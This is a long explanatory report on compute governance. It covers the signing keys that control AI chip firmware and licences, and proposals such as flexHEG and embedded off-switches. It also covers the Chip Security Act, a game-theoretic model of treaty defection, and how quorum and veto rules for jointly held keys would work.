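# Shared International Custody of the Keys That Govern AI Chips

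## What an AI chip governance key is and who holds one today

Companies train and run large AI models on specialised processors, most of them graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American firm Nvidia. These chips run firmware, the low-level software that starts the device and controls what its circuits may do. They accept new firmware only if it has a valid digital signature, which can be made only with a secret number called a private signing key. A governance key is a private signing key whose signature an AI chip requires before it accepts new rules or continues to run.

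In the 2020s researchers began to propose that governments use such keys to enforce limits on AI. The early proposals mostly served export controls; later ones also covered international agreements, such as limits on the computing power used to train a model. Some proposals call for shared international custody, which would give the signing authority to several states jointly, or to an international body, so that no single state or company could change the rules alone.

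### How a signature controls a chip

Signing keys come in pairs, one private and one public. In the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA), a widely used scheme, the private key is a large random number *d*. The public key is the point *Q* = *d*·*G*, where *G* is a published point on an elliptic curve and *d*·*G* means *d* copies of *G* added together. A computer can calculate *Q* from *d* almost instantly, but nobody has found a practical way to recover *d* from *Q* on an ordinary computer. The owner can therefore publish *Q* and keep *d* secret.

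To release firmware, the maker runs the file through a hash function, which reduces it to a short fingerprint that changes if a single bit of the file changes. The maker combines the fingerprint with *d* to produce the signature and ships it with the file. When the chip starts, a small program in its read-only memory recomputes the fingerprint and uses *Q* to check the signature against it. The check succeeds only if someone who had *d* signed that exact file. If it fails, the chip does not load the file.

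All of this fails if an attacker can swap the public key for their own, so chipmakers fix it in the silicon. Nvidia, for example, fuses keys onto its H100 GPU at manufacture, and a secure boot process uses them to verify the signed firmware. This example comes from *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 proposed mechanisms, which draws on a RAND Corporation report for it. For future chips, Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, prefers to draw the public key into the circuit layout itself, because a factory that writes keys in after manufacture can write the wrong one, by accident or on purpose.

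Firmware runs beneath all the software the owner installs. Whoever signs it can slow the chip, cap its links to other chips, make it wait for weekly permission to run, or lift all of these limits, and the owner cannot load a different version. The chip's maker could share some of this power by shipping firmware that contains a second public key and checks rule files against it. A regulator could then sign rules without access to the maker's own key. But as long as the maker alone holds the firmware signing key, its next release could remove the second key and undo any rules others have signed.

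### Policy updates, licences and device lists

A governance key can sign three different kinds of message, and a forged one does different damage in each case.

A policy update is a signed change to the rules a chip enforces, delivered as firmware or as a separate rule file. It typically goes to every chip of a type, so a bad update affects all of them. An old update's signature remains valid, which is a problem when the new rules are stricter and the owner prefers the old ones. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose that a chip stop operating if it has not installed an update within a set period, such as three months. The signers could shorten or lengthen that period as needed.

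A licence is a signed, expiring permission without which a chip stops or slows. It does not change the rules the chip follows. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report on an August 2024 workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers, calls this scheme offline licensing. In the RAND version that Ansari describes, a GPU whose licence runs out drops to 1% of its computing performance. RAND compared this to Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor features for paying customers. A forged licence lets one chip keep working until that licence expires.

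The key can also sign a list of trusted devices. Each governed chip would hold a private key and use it for attestation, which means signing a statement about the firmware and rules it is running. A recipient can trust this statement only if it knows which public keys belong to genuine chips. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues want chips to release a powerful AI model only to other specifically approved devices, and a signed list is an obvious way to tell each chip which devices those are. Anyone able to sign the list could add a counterfeit device, and the other chips would then send it models and accept its false reports.

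### From operating licences to embedded off-switches

The proposals were a response to chip smuggling. In January 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, observed that American export controls on AI chips were hard to enforce and that smugglers were already getting chips into China. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) outlines a hardened security module for every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would let the chip run only if its firmware was valid and up to date and, where the rules required an operating licence, the licence was current. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically, and could refuse to renew it for a chip acquired in breach of an export agreement.

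CNAS pointed out that much of the technology already existed. iPhones use it to block unauthorised apps, and Google uses it to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Commercial versions typically do not withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip, and CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to fix this. In its plan, a single company or agency signs the licences, and international agreements are a later use.

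The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, expanded the range of possible signers. David "davidad" Dalrymple developed the original concept, which circulated in 2024 in a memo and an interim report. In April 2025 Petrie, Dalrymple and colleagues completed three reports for the British research agency ARIA. One is an overview, and the others cover technical options and uses in governance. The reports broadened the definition of flexHEG, and an appendix discusses feasibility problems in the original vision.

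A flexHEG device puts the AI chip and a small secure processor, the guarantee processor, into one tamper-proof enclosure. The guarantee processor sits between the chip and the outside world, sees the data and instructions that pass, and can enforce a ruleset. Petrie and colleagues allow the ruleset to be set by anyone from the chip's owner up to "a quorum of states", meaning a group in which some agreed number must sign. Opening the enclosure wipes the chip's secrets and, optionally, blows fuses that permanently disable it. The tamper circuit is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely, which means a keyholder could withhold permission from a chip but could not destroy it by command.

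The argument for this is that rival states want proof of each other's restraint but cannot find an inspector that every major power would trust. An open-source, auditable device could take the inspector's place. That holds for verification, where the device only reports what happened. If the device also enforces rules, it is only as neutral as the people who sign them, so states would have to trust whoever holds the signing key.

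Petrie's September 2025 off-switch paper addresses another weakness, reliance on a single security component. He had earlier proposed an off-switch in firmware, which relies on the security hardware that chips already have, so an attacker who breaks that hardware defeats the whole off-switch. The newer design spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block controls a minor but necessary piece of logic, such as a switch that routes data left or right, and independently checks for permission. To defeat this design, an attacker must disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control.

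Each block works only while it has a current permission, so a chip that stops receiving new ones shuts down. Engineers call this a deadman's switch, after the handle that halts a train when the driver lets go. A "stop" signal would be less reliable because it has to reach the chip, and the chips that matter most are the least likely to receive it. A smuggler can take them to an unknown place, shield them and never connect them to the internet. That isolation would let them ignore a stop signal indefinitely, but it would also cut them off from the new permissions they need to keep running.

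A renewal starts when the block generates a nonce, a random number it has not used before, and sends it out, probably through the chip's owner. The authorising party signs a licence for that nonce. The block checks the signature against its built-in public key and, if it is valid, adds a set amount to a usage allowance. Each operation reduces the allowance by one, and when it reaches zero the block halts the logic it controls. The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so restarting the chip provides no extra operations. The block counts operations instead of hours, so it does not need a trustworthy clock.

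The nonce prevents an owner from replaying an old licence. Petrie estimates the chance that a new 128-bit nonce matches one that already has a licence at about 10⁻²⁵, assuming a million chips with a thousand blocks each, two licences per block per day and five years of use. He calculates a total of 36 trillion licences, but the correct total is 3.65 trillion, which lowers the chance to about 10⁻²⁶.

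Signature-checking circuitry takes up little of a chip. A compact ECDSA checker needs about 9,000 logic gates, or under 40,000 transistors at four per gate. Ten thousand checkers would use about 400 million transistors, or about 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

A thief who had the private key could sign unlimited licences, and every block would accept them, however many blocks there were. Destroying the key would be as bad, because all the chips would stop permanently. Petrie recommends distributed backups, tamper-resistant storage, separate keys for separate batches of chips and a rule that several independent parties must cooperate to sign. He also suggests licences that last for days, so that during a network failure there is time to send new ones by satellite or bring them in on a storage device.

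Quantum computers may one day break common public-key schemes, so Petrie would add some blocks that rely on secrets stored both in the chip and with the authorising party. In one variant, each block has 10,000 secret bits and every licence reveals 50 of them. The authorising party would then have to guard a large database of secrets, which would be much more awkward for several states to hold jointly than one signing key. Petrie designs mainly against a covert private project with about a billion dollars, and treats a state that openly tries to unlock its own chips as the ambitious case. Under an international agreement, that case would be the normal one, because the parties are states and the chips are on their soil.

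### Chipmakers sign, governments want to know where the chips are

As of late 2026, only chipmakers sign the firmware of their AI chips. The United States has been moving towards location verification, in which a server at a known place sends the chip a random challenge, the chip responds using its own secret, and the server times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, so a fast response shows that the chip is near the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than a million dollars to set up and run for several years. The method needs no governance key because the server checks the chip's response, whereas with firmware the chip checks a signature from outside.

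The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would write something of this kind into law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. That version did not require companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown, and it accepted existing security practices as compliance, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), which drew on Bloomberg's coverage. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer who disclaims any legal experience, quotes the committee text. The text defines a "chip security mechanism" to include software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including periodic audits, and gives the Commerce Department a year from enactment to impose the requirement.

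By early December the bill was close to passage but not yet law. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported, citing unnamed people, that the last lawmaker whose consent it needed had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill with minimal changes. Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century. The chip bill would have the Commerce Department require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism on advanced AI chips sent abroad. The mechanism would show where a chip is but would not let anyone switch off a chip that ended up in the wrong place, as Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) noted.

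Until recently, people disagreed about whether tracking works. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, then told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said that of course they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. This is one interested legislator's recollection, but Nvidia's conduct since then has supported it.

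On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control arm. Nvidia introduced it in 2025 to help operators monitor their machines, and says it now covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. According to O'Gara and colleagues, a leading developer uses roughly that many H100s to train one frontier system, so coverage is still small.

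Foster wants to go further. He has said he will introduce a bill next year that would require each advanced processor to have an operating licence and verify it before connecting. The bill would be much closer to the CNAS design than to the Chip Security Act. It would also create a licence-signing key, and Congress would have to decide whether a company or an agency holds it.

### How ready the parts are

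Ansari rates each mechanism on a four-step scale adapted from engineers' technology readiness levels, which run from 1 to 9. "Currently deployable" covers levels 7 to 9. "Near-term" covers levels 4 to 6, where a mechanism needs engineering work but no basic research. "Requires R&D" covers levels 2 and 3, where a mechanism is plausible but has no working prototype. "Speculative" means level 1.

| Mechanism | Rating, April 2026 | Main obstacle |
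|---|---|---|
| Location checks by signal timing, in software | Near-term | Purpose-built spoofing equipment, so far a theoretical worry |
| Location checks in hardened hardware | Requires R&D | Strong tamper resistance |
| Licences built on existing commercial security features | Near-term | Weak against an attacker who has the chip in hand |
| Licences that hold against a state | Requires R&D | A substantial but narrowing gap from commercial practice |
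| Embedded off-switches | Requires R&D | Years to design new chips and displace old ones |
| Remote slowing or disabling | Requires R&D; politically speculative | Many states would reject one party's power to disable their chips |
| Approval by several parties' signatures | Speculative | No prototype |

The ratings rest on published work, and where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious figure. A chipmaker's private capabilities may be ahead of the ratings, as Foster's account of Nvidia suggests. Petrie and colleagues are more hopeful than Ansari. They say they are confident that some variant of flexHEG is feasible, but concede that early versions may have to compromise on security. Much of the disagreement comes from assuming different attackers.

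Time is the harder constraint. CNAS estimates that development would take 18 months to four years, and Ansari adds four more years before enough of the new chips are in use. If the leading firms began at the start of 2027, governed chips would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Chips already in data centres would stay outside the scheme unless their makers signed firmware to bring them in.

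The mechanism that shared custody needs has the lowest rating in the table. Ansari's entry covers several proposals, including the flexHEG idea that all or most of a defined set of governments must approve an operating licence. Its open questions are mostly organisational: how the parties manage the keys, who the signatories are, what happens when one of them does not answer, and how much delay the approvals would add before a training run can start.

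## Deciding what the shared keys may do

Before states can share a governance key, they have to agree on what its signature can make a chip do. A key that can stop a rival's data centres gives its holders far more leverage over each other than one that only certifies devices as genuine, so states will want much stronger guarantees before they accept it.

Proposals for AI agreements already cover most of this range. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the policies in eight of them by type. Seven include a registry of chip locations, four include verification mechanisms on the chip, four include kill-switches, and three would make chips depend on licences checked by their firmware. The paper considers only technical feasibility, not sovereignty, so its counts show what drafters want, and states may accept less.

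### Four powers, from least to most

The weakest power worth sharing is control of the signed list of genuine devices. A wrongful signature would add a counterfeit to the list, and one counterfeit may be enough to do serious harm. Aarne and Petrie (2025) point out in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that stealing a powerful model may take a single compromised device, whereas evading limits on training takes many. If the key holders refuse to sign for a legitimate new chip, it still computes, but its owner cannot use it to receive protected models or to give other states proof they will accept.

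The holders might also sign the software that measures and reports a chip's work, such as how much computation went into a training run or which safety tests were run on a model. This software does not restrict what the owner can run on the chip. A wrongful signature could spread a version that reports compliance whatever the chip is doing, or one that leaks the data passing through the guarantee processor. A withheld signature leaves a known bug in place, and other states would gradually stop believing the reports, though the chips would keep running. Joint signing protects only the software. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, explains that attestation also depends on the chip's own private key, and that an owner who extracts this key can forge reports without anyone's signature.

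This power stays mild only if the hardware limits it. In the flexHEG design, the processor that reports on the AI chip can also block it, so a group entitled to update the reporting software could sign a version that blocks the chip. Designers could prevent this by giving the processor no means of interrupting the chip. They could also let owners decline updates, while attestation shows everyone else which version each chip runs. Owners could then refuse a version that restricted them, though some would also keep versions with known flaws.

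With enforced rules, the chip itself blocks certain work, such as training a model above a computing threshold unless the model passes safety checks. A wrongful signature could remove a limit that the parties still want, or impose one they never agreed to. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a controlling group signing a rule to slow a type of chip or AI model used mainly by one state. The rule would apply to every chip but mainly harm that state. A withheld signature is more serious here because chips lock or drop to a baseline of permitted uses once an update expires, so a party can use the approaching deadline to extract concessions.

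By withholding a licence, the key holders can stop a particular owner's chips, even if that owner has broken no rule. A wrongly issued licence does limited damage because it expires. Petrie and colleagues describe a narrower version that requires licences only for risky activities, such as very large training runs, and grants them to developers who have passed an audit. Harack and colleagues suggest licences that set how fast the hardware may run, so that states in a dispute could cut each other's capacity in small steps before shutting anything down, though they call the idea very hypothetical. They also note that the state under inspection could run the licensing system itself while the other states watched, in which case nobody would need to share a licensing key.

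### Uniform rules or case-by-case decisions

A uniform rule makes it hard for the people who write it to single anyone out, but a chip can evaluate only the computation it is given. An engineer repairing a computer system and a criminal attacking it may ask an AI model to find the same vulnerabilities, and no rule on the chip can distinguish between them. People who issue licences, however, can consider who the owner is and what the owner has done elsewhere.

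Licences are most useful for chips that go missing. Suppose a government reports a shipment lost but has moved it to a secret data centre. Under a verification scheme, it stops sending reports from those chips. If the chips need licences, the parties can let the licences lapse, but the other states then want proof that nobody has secretly issued new ones. Petrie and colleagues note that it is technically harder to prove that no licence exists than to prove that one does. Harack and colleagues observe that if shared custody requires every party to take part in each signature, each can be sure that no valid licence exists without its participation.

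Licences add less for chips in declared buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that every registered facility has inspectors and cameras, and that its operator can, as a last resort, cut power to all the chips from one point. Licences also do nothing about older chips that never check for them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company. Epoch attributed 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the part of enforcement that would fail first as dangerous AI comes to need less computing power, and no choice of powers for the shared keys would fix that.

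Some designs fall between a uniform rule and a licence. A chip could lock unless signal timing shows that it is near an authorised server. Whoever runs the servers decides where chips may work, but cannot single out individual chips if their messages are anonymous. Petrie and colleagues concede that an operator could undermine this protection by ignoring anonymous messages. They also describe binding commitments, in which an owner irrevocably ties its own chips to a set of rules for a fixed period. Two states could take turns committing more of their chips, and renew the commitments well before they lapse. This would give them much of the assurance of enforced rules without an outside body to write them.

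### Enforced rules against checked promises

Aarne and Petrie compare two kinds of comprehensive agreement. In a verification-based agreement, chips prove what they did and states enforce the terms, most likely by abandoning their own restraint if another member cheats. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips themselves enforce jointly signed rules.

A government that regrets joining cannot change the ruleset alone. If it has chip factories, it can start making chips without the mechanism, but that takes time and gives the other members a chance to react. The rules also still apply to a stolen chip, so inspectors might eventually leave most chips untracked. Aarne and Petrie think smaller states would gain too, because a ruleset that needs their signature gives them a lasting say over how stronger states use AI.

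Such rules are hard to write. A program on the chip would have to decide from technical data alone whether a computation is dangerous, and the people writing it would be regulating technology that even its developers do not fully understand. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect a mixture of a few outright bans enforced on the chip and an obligation to share verifiable test results for other powerful models.

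The bigger danger is that one member secretly escapes the restrictions, for example by finding a firmware flaw that unlocks all its chips at once. Its rivals' chips stay restricted until they find a flaw of their own or the parties sign a release, and the cheating state can refuse to sign. It therefore keeps its lead longer than it would under a verification-based agreement, where the others have unrestricted chips and can respond as soon as they detect the cheating. Aarne and Petrie warn that even the possibility of this could make a ruleset unacceptable to major states.

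### A two-bloc model of defection

In an appendix to the same report, Aarne and Petrie use a simple game to estimate when an agreement would hold. Two blocs each choose between keeping to the agreement and secretly breaking it. Once one bloc detects cheating by the other, both race without limits. Each bloc values the present balance of power, with the agreement in force, at 1. Losing the race counts as 0, and so does a catastrophe such as a great-power war or the loss of human control over AI. Three other numbers settle the outcome:

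- *W* is the value of winning the race, relative to 1.
- *p* is the probability that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe.
- *q* is the probability that the bloc that defects first wins, if there is no catastrophe.

The first bloc to defect can expect a payoff of *W* × (1 − *p*) × *q*, and the other bloc can expect *W* × (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*). The agreement is stable when the first defector's payoff is less than 1, because neither side then gains by cheating.

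Aarne and Petrie set *W* at 1.5 and *p* at 10%. They base *p* on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They raise it to 10% because the survey figure allows for the possibility that states coordinate, and a race could also cause smaller catastrophes. With these values, the agreement is stable if the first defector's chance of winning is at most 1 ÷ 1.35, or about 74%, the figure in their appendix. Their main text gives 75%, but at that chance defection is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 1.0125, very slightly more than staying, while the betrayed bloc can expect about 0.34.

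A percentage point matters little, but the value of winning matters a lot. With the risk of catastrophe held at 10%, the results are:

| Value of winning (*W*) | First defector's payoff at a 75% chance | Agreement holds if the first defector's chance is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.81 | 93% |
| 1.5 | 1.01 | 74% |
| 2 | 1.35 | 56% |
| 2.5 | 1.69 | 44% |

In the last row, where *W* is above about 2.2, a bloc would rather race at even odds than stay in the agreement, so no improvement in detection could save the agreement. Aarne and Petrie say that *W* would be between 2 and 10 for states that value extra territory and resources in proportion to their size, and near 1 for states content with what they have. Their choice of 1.5 therefore assumes fairly contented states. They acknowledge that defection becomes extremely tempting at a *W* of 2 unless the risk of catastrophe is around a third.

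The appendix also contains a wrong formula. Aarne and Petrie write that cooperation is stable, whatever the defector's chance of winning, if *p* exceeds 1/*W*, but their payoffs give a threshold of 1 − 1/*W*. At a *W* of 1.5, the correction lowers the necessary risk from two-thirds to one-third, which helps the case for agreement, but at a *W* of 3 it raises it from one-third to two-thirds.

The same calculation applies to joining. A bloc already ahead in AI might have an 80% chance of winning without any agreement. Aarne and Petrie say joining could still make sense for it, but at their example values racing is worth 1.08 to that bloc and the agreement is worth 1. For joining to make sense, the risk of catastrophe would have to be above about 17%, or the weaker bloc would have to offer concessions that raise the value of the agreement by 8%. Aarne and Petrie mention such concessions as an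 option.

They doubt that a state would regard defeat by a human rival as equal to nuclear war or destruction by AI, as the model assumes. If defeat were worth 0.2 instead of 0, the first defector's payoff in their example would rise from 1.01 to about 1.06. They also acknowledge that the model treats defection as all or nothing, although real states might refuse one inspection or quietly research ways to break the chips. And they concede that the model implausibly predicts that, if the risk is high enough, even a bloc certain to win the race would never defect. In practice, such a bloc could use its lead to slow down and reduce the danger. They expect their broad conclusions to hold in a more realistic model, but the sensitivity to *W* suggests more caution, since nobody can measure how much a government wants to win.

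### Why verification may hold better, and when it would not

The choice of key powers affects the model mainly through *q*. Under a verification-based agreement, the other bloc can respond quickly, so Aarne and Petrie expect *q* to stay fairly close to 50%. At 50%, with their other example values, defection is worth 0.675, compared with 1 for staying. If a bloc breaks the chips under a ruleset while its rivals remain bound, *q* might reach 90%, which would make defection worth about 1.2. Aarne and Petrie therefore think a verification-based agreement would probably be more stable, as long as its checks are good enough to deal with the risks that motivated it.

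The comparison is somewhat unfair to rulesets because the model starts with a successful defection. It leaves out states that spend years looking for a flaw and find none, and states that inspectors catch trying. Under a verification-based agreement, by contrast, a government can defect simply by deciding to.

A verification-based agreement could also collapse faster. Its members would have large stocks of unrestricted chips that they could immediately use for whatever the agreement had forbidden, so the race would start suddenly and be more dangerous. In the model, this extra danger raises *p* and makes the agreement more stable, because everyone has more to fear from a breakdown. But if the agreement broke down anyway, everyone would face that greater danger.

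The ranking reverses if breaking the rules for a short time could bring a decisive advantage, or cause catastrophic damage, before anyone could respond. Only chips that refuse the work would then help. In April 2025 Aarne and Petrie thought this scenario implausible, because near-real-time verification would give a state only hours to finish. That judgement depends on what AI systems can do, so the parties would have to revisit it as models improve.

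Two other works also put verification first. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how to govern AI models in use, assigns verification and cross-border structure to international agreements and leaves run-time enforcement to domestic regulators and marketplaces. It rates cryptographic signing as the strongest mechanism for states acting together, once they recognise the same signer, key infrastructure and verification policy. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with much stricter aims, starts by locating chips and giving inspectors continuous physical access, and leaves tamper-resistant on-chip mechanisms to later development. States following this order could first share a device list and verification software, then add enforced rules if verification proved too slow.

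### The risk of abuse

Aarne and Petrie accept that a global system for controlling computing power could serve its controllers' political interests. Their first safeguard is to limit the agreement to genuine threats to international security, a limit that members could write into national law or even their constitutions. Only specialised AI chips would enforce rules, so personal phones and computers would stay outside the system. A government that controls its own courts could reinterpret these promises. "Safety" can also be interpreted broadly, and Aarne and Petrie note that states disagree about whether it covers bias or misinformation.

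They regard verification as the least dangerous power because it adds no direct way to coerce owners. Owners would know what they were proving and could refuse an illegal demand. Their chips would keep running if they refused, though they may still face sanctions, since the agreement depends on punishing states that will not verify. This protection again requires hardware that prevents reporting software from being turned into software that blocks the chips.

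For enforced rules, the main safeguard is that several states must consent to every change. For licences, Aarne and Petrie suggest that a signature from any one of a group of major states should be enough, so disabling an owner's chips would require all of them to refuse. This protects owners well but weakens the licence as a sanction, because a state that wanted to keep its own "missing" chips running could sign for them alone, which joint signing would prevent. The parties cannot guard against both wrongful shutdowns and secret licences, so they would need to decide which they fear more.

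Rules could also restrict later rules. The easiest version to build is a ratchet, which lets rules become more permissive over time but never stricter. It needs no special mechanism if owners may decline updates, because they would install only those that gave them more freedom. However, the parties could not tighten limits when they learned of a new danger, or force owners to fix a flaw that let prohibited work through. Aarne and Petrie can imagine states adopting a ratchet after a major AI incident, when they might begin with very strict rules and loosen them as they learned which uses were safe. They think a general ban on rules that favour particular states would be too hard to express in precise technical terms.

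Their last argument is that governments would accept such a system only if they believed AI was as dangerous as nuclear technology, in which case they would impose some form of control anyway. Shared control could be more transparent than one government's control and protect private data better. This argument holds when the threat is one state acting alone. Requiring several signatures does much less for people whom all the key-holding governments would like to restrict, such as dissidents in every member country or states outside the group. The baseline of permitted computing matters more for protecting them than the number of signatures.

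## Setting the quorum, the votes and the veto

Once the parties agree what the shared keys may do, they have to decide how many of them must sign before a chip accepts a change. Under a *k*-of-*n* quorum rule, any *k* of the *n* authorised parties can together sign a valid update. Raising *k* makes it harder for a few parties to impose rules on the others, but easier for a few to block every change.

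### How many can impose a rule and how many can block one

Any *k* of the *n* parties can together pass an update. A group needs at least *n* − *k* + 1 members to block one, because that leaves fewer than *k* parties to sign.

| Rule | Parties needed to impose a rule | Parties needed to block every change | Keys the group can lose without a freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
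| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 of 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 of 9 | 7 | 3 | 2 |

The two middle columns always add up to *n* + 1. If the parties raise the threshold to make collusion harder, they make a freeze easier by the same amount, unless they also admit new members. Moving from 5 of 7 to 7 of 9, for example, means that imposing a rule takes seven parties instead of five, while blocking one still takes three.

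Aarne and Petrie write that a major state needs at least *n* − *k* votes to block new rules by itself, but it needs *n* − *k* + 1. Under a 5-of-7 quorum, a state with two votes could not stop the other five from passing a rule. The error would matter if negotiators copied it into a treaty. If an update needs 70 of 100 votes to pass, a state needs 31 votes to veto it, not 30.

A lost key has the same effect as a refusal to sign. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to void its election because one of three trustees permanently lost his part of the key to the encrypted votes, as Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* recounts. The system needed all three parts so that no two trustees could collude to read the ballots. heise online's *WTF* observes that the cryptographers had evidently thought collusion a much bigger risk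 than a lockout. The association held the election again with a 2-of-3 rule.

The table also assumes that the parties act independently. Suppose that four of seven approvers belong to one alliance and three to its rival. With a 5-of-7 quorum, each alliance can block the other. But the four need only one more signature to pass a rule, while the three need two, so the four can put all their pressure on the weakest member of the other side.

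### Unanimity or a supermajority

In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, every policy update needs signatures from all members of a small group of states or blocs, called approvers. The factory writes the approvers' public keys into each guarantee processor during assembly. Because any approver can veto a change, rules pass only when all approvers agree that a risk is real, and no group can use the system to push its own politics.

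Unanimity is harder to reach with each added approver. A new restriction passes only if the approver least worried about the danger accepts it, and a larger group is more likely to include someone who isn't worried. A larger group also takes longer to agree, and AI technology changes quickly. If only powerful states are approvers, smaller states have little reason to join, so Aarne and Petrie suggest that a bloc of them could act as one approver.

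When every approver has a veto, any change to the rules needs everyone's consent, so the least worried approver can block stricter rules and the most worried can block looser ones. The content of the first ruleset therefore matters at least as much as the voting rule.

The alternative is to require a supermajority, perhaps with more votes for some states than others. Aarne and Petrie think that even a large multinational company might have enough leverage to get a vote. They expect major states to demand enough votes to block any change, because the others could otherwise combine against them, for example to punish a state for a political dispute or to force the leading AI developer to share its technology.

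Letting a supermajority overrule one state could prevent that state from accumulating too much power. Aarne and Petrie suggest that governments might accept such a rule if they were unsure enough whether it would be used against them. That condition is hard to meet today because the United States and China can both guess who the likely targets are, and a government that expects to be a target will want a veto.

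Giving each state several votes, held by independent representatives, would not help much. Aarne and Petrie expect governments to make their representatives vote together.

### Different thresholds for different changes

The parties need not choose one threshold for everything. The technical volume of the flexHEG series, by Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describes how a guarantee processor would count. It skips any signature from an unlisted signer or from one it has already counted, checks the rest, and accepts the update once it has found *k* valid ones. (Cryptographers can also have *k* parties make one joint signature, so that the chip has only one to check.)

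The number of approvals required can depend on the type of update. Petrie and Aarne suggest a supermajority for whole-system updates and a smaller majority for changing a number in a settings file within a fixed range. With seven approvers, for example, any four might be allowed to set the training limit anywhere between two agreed values, while setting it outside them would require six. The lower threshold is safe only if those four cannot also change the range. Otherwise they could widen it a little at a time until it no longer restrained them.

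An update can also change who may sign later updates and how many signatures they need. In the talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) says that changing the quorum should itself require a quorum. One state or a few allies could then start the system and add more countries later without making new chips. But a state that starts as the sole signer would have to sign an update that ends its sole control, and nothing in the chip can force it to do so.

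The threshold for changing the list of signers or the voting rules limits every other protection. If five of seven approvers can rewrite the list, a rule that requires all seven doesn't protect the other two, because the five can remove them and then act unanimously. The parties would therefore need to set the threshold for these changes at least as high as for any other decision, although a unanimity requirement would also let each member veto its own removal.

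Dalrymple also wants policies to be updatable quickly, perhaps every ten minutes, so that governments can respond to an AI catastrophe while it is happening. A group of governments is unlikely to agree on a new policy that fast. They could sign emergency rules in advance and keep them in reserve, or allow a few members to impose a restriction that lapses after a day or two. The second option would let those few members temporarily freeze the chips, so it would need limits on how often they could do this.

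### Expiry dates and the hostage problem

Updates expire so that owners cannot stay on old, looser rules. In the flexHEG example, they last three months. An onboard clock tracks when each update expires. Aarne and Petrie suggest a lifetime of about one month for the earliest versions, when engineers are most likely to need to fix bugs quickly, and longer ones as the firmware becomes more stable.

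Chips could instead report which version of the rules they run, and the other parties could retaliate against owners who fall behind. If chips can return to an older version, an owner can install the new rules, report this, and then switch back. Blocking the switch back creates a different problem, because a state can wait until everyone else is locked into stricter rules and be the only one still able to do what they forbid.

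Petrie and Aarne describe another way to force updates, using short-lived licences that name the oldest firmware version still allowed. A chip running an older version stops until its owner updates it. An owner can ignore a new rule until the current licence expires, so shorter licences bring rules into force faster but make more work for operators. Isolated data centres could receive frequent licences through a data diode, a link that lets data in but not out. If a licence limits operations instead of time, the owner could leave the chip idle and save up usage for later.

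Expiry also lets any approver demand concessions by withholding its signature as the deadline nears. Aarne and Petrie worry most about an approver that has secretly broken the mechanism on its own chips. By refusing to sign, it could shut down everyone else's chips while its own kept running.

Their answer is to let a smaller group extend the lifetime of the current version without changing its content. An extension rule has to balance two dangers, which for three approvers work out as follows:

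| Signatures needed to extend | Approvers needed to shut down every chip | Approvers needed to keep old rules running after a new update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 3 |

Aarne and Petrie point out that two of the three could refuse extensions together and make demands of the third, even though the middle row looks like a fair compromise. Some people might welcome this leverage, since a minority could use it to win a fairer share of AI's benefits or stricter safety rules.

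### A deadlock among three blocs

Suppose that blocs A, B and C must all sign each update and that updates last three months. A and B want to lower the limit on training runs. C will sign only if A and B lift an export ban.

| Month | No extension possible | Any two blocs can extend |
|---|---|---|
| January | Version 7 takes effect and is valid until 31 March. A and B propose version 8, with the lower limit, and C refuses to sign. | The same. |
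| February | Chips run normally. Data-centre operators prepare for a shutdown. | Chips run normally. A and B announce that they will extend version 7 if talks fail. |
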